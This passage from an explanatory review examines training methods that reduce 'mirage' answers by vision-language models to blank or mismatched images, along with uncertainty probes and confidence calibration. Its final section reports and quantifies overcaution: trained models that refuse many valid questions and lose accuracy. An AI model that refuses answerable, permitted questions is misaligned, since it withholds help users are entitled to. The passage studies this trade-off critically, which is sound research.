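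The researchers then repeated only the second stage, using different training examples. The first three columns of figures give mirage rates for each kind of invalid image. All values are percentages.

| Training examples | Black | Same kind | Unrelated | Refusals on correct images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 | 49.0 |
| Correct images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
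| Correct and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Correct images and wrong ones of the same kind | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 53.8 |
| All four versions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 51.8 |
| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 | 56.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct images made the fault far worse. Adding black images eliminated mirages on them but left the mirage rate on wrong images above 90%. Training on unanswerable questions about correct images didn't help much either, even though those examples used the same refusal. As with scrambled sentences, protection depends heavily on which invalid inputs the training covers.

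The overall mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.0% to 72.6% after the first stage alone, in which the model learned to match questions and images. A model can therefore hold information about whether an image fits the question and still not use it when it writes an answer.

The improvement carried over to MMStar, a separate benchmark, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed at about 56%. The researchers used a different method to pick the wrong images for MMStar, but the kinds of invalid image were the same as in training. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the image, the trained models did no better than the original.

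The rates are approximate because a language model judged the responses. In a check against human labels, only 60% of the responses it labelled as mirages really were. It missed few mirages, so the true rates are probably lower, both before and after training.

### Rewarding the model for using the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, also train on damaged images, but their aim is to make the model look at the image more carefully. They start from a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, and add three terms to the quantity it maximises:

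γ · KL(π(o | q, I) ‖ π(o | q, I_mask)) − η₁ H[π] − η₂ H[π_mask]

Here π is the model's distribution over responses o, q is the question, I is the full image, and I_mask is the same image with a random subset of its patches hidden, typically 60%. The KL term rewards the model for writing responses that would be much less probable given the masked image. The other two terms reward low entropy on both the full and the masked image, so on the masked image they do the opposite of entropy regularisation.

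Wang and colleagues added the entropy terms to keep training stable. The KL divergence has no upper limit, and when γ was too large the model began to write unrelated tokens. Entropy rose on both images as this happened, and penalising it prevented the collapse at moderate values of γ. (The published definition of H is log π, without the minus sign that it needs. Used literally, it would reward high entropy.)

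The KL term can give a model a much larger reward for becoming confident in a different answer on the masked image than for becoming unsure. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the full image. If its output on the masked image is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37. If it is (0.01, 0.99), the divergence is 3.82.

The method raised the average accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 58.8% to 61.7%, and its accuracy on the tasks that depend most on the image from 54.1% to 59.4%. This is evidence that comparing full and damaged inputs can make a model use more of its input, which is what Feng and colleagues wanted. But the benchmarks test only questions whose images are present, so a model trained this way might still produce mirages when an image is missing.

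Hiding the whole image worked less well than hiding 60% to 80% of it, and made collapse more likely. Wang and colleagues explain that a completely black image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. The same shortcut could limit any method whose negative set contains only completely blank inputs.

### Examples on which low confidence is right

Low confidence can also be correct when a question has a clear answer but the model is likely to get it wrong. Such examples are becoming scarce as models get better at existing test questions. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, create them by weakening the model instead of reducing the input.

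One method weakens a model with either dropout, which adds random noise to the attention layers, or unlearning, which trains the model to do worse on questions it used to answer easily. The method then trains a probe, a single linear layer that reads the weakened model's internal activations and estimates the probability that its answer is correct, and applies this probe to the original model. If doubt produces similar activations in both models, the probe should detect it in the original.

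The tests covered three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The probe read the activations either before or after the model wrote its answer, which makes 12 combinations of model, question set and reading time. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Dropout improved the score over that of a probe trained on the unweakened model in 11 combinations, and unlearning did so in 10.

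The improved probes were still poor on the harder questions. Always estimating 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, and only one of the 12 new probes did better than that on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Most of the improvement came from lower estimates overall. Dropout made the probe worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in half of the combinations.

Hager and colleagues also tested a substitute that is closer to training on reduced inputs. They trained the probe on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous, without weakening the model. This improved the Brier score in only 8 of the 12 combinations, and made it worse in all four that used the Phi-4 model. The probe often became much worse at ranking answers, and in two combinations it did worse than chance. (The text says three, but the published results contain two.)

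They conclude that recognising ambiguous questions and recognising one's own likely mistakes are too different for training on one to help with the other. If so, a model trained to be unsure on reduced inputs may remain over-confident on complete but difficult questions. The test isn't decisive, because AmbigQA contains general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, while the test questions were multiple-choice and mostly scientific. It also doesn't count against using reduced inputs for their original purpose, since the probes were given no reduced inputs.

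A small experiment shows what happens when examples of low confidence are missing. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a percentage. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times and set the target confidence by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for ten.

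As originally planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model would not train on wrong answers. Nearly all of these had high targets. The trained model's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.509, compared with 0.554 before training. Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the same targets among the questions at random, the AUROC was 0.501.

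The successful version came after the planned experiment failed, and it has not been replicated. It produced only two levels of confidence. The model was right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% confidence and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%, so its ECE was still about 18%. Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points with or without the extra questions, so training on wrong answers was probably not the cause. The result supports the basic idea behind the entropy term, that a model needs training examples where low confidence is the right response.

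Each of these later methods keeps part of the original approach, but none rewards high entropy on reduced text. TIDE keeps the negative set, *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* keeps the comparison between complete and damaged inputs, and the confidence training keeps the low-confidence targets.

### What it costs when a model declines too often

A classifier trained with too strong an entropy term becomes unsure about ordinary inputs. The equivalent fault in a model that writes its answers is over-abstention, which means declining to answer a question that the input settles. Untreated models seldom do this. In *AbstentionBench*, when models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

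The four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with TIDE refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions with correct images, and the versions with the fewest mirages refused most often. One version of InternVL3-8B had a mirage rate of 2.9% but refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The differences between versions of the same model came from random variation between training runs with the same settings.

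Ahmed and colleagues note that the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B barely changed from that of the original model, but ordinary fine-tuning would have improved it more. Fine-tuning on correct images alone raised accuracy from 49.0% to 56.2%, whereas fine-tuning on all four versions raised it to only 51.8%. Teaching the model to decline therefore lost more than half of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

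Some unwanted refusals can be removed without retraining. Lowering the logit of the token that begins a refusal reduced refusals on correct images in one version from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. This works like moving a classifier's confidence threshold.

Alternatives that need no training also make models refuse valid questions. Instructing the original model to abstain when the image did not support the question reduced its mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of valid questions. Asking it to check first whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8% but raised refusals to 71.4%. A separate model that rejected poorly matched images did as well as TIDE on mirages, with slightly fewer refusals. But TIDE answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for the filter, because a filter can only discard answers, not improve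 them.

Text models face the same trade-off. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned an open model from Mistral with information about whether the context was sufficient. It abstained more often but gave fewer correct answers. They had more success with a small separate model that decides when to answer, using the main model's confidence and an estimate of whether the context is sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers among answered questions by 2% to 10%.

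Whether over-abstention is acceptable depends on how common invalid inputs are. Three quarters of the images in the TIDE test are blank or wrong, far more than most systems would receive. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images fail to upload and arrive black. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent about 7 mirages and cause about 121 additional refusals on valid images. The two numbers would be equal if about one image in seven were black. A hospital might still accept 121 unnecessary requests for a human check to avoid 7 invented findings, but few people would want that trade-off in an app that describes holiday photographs.
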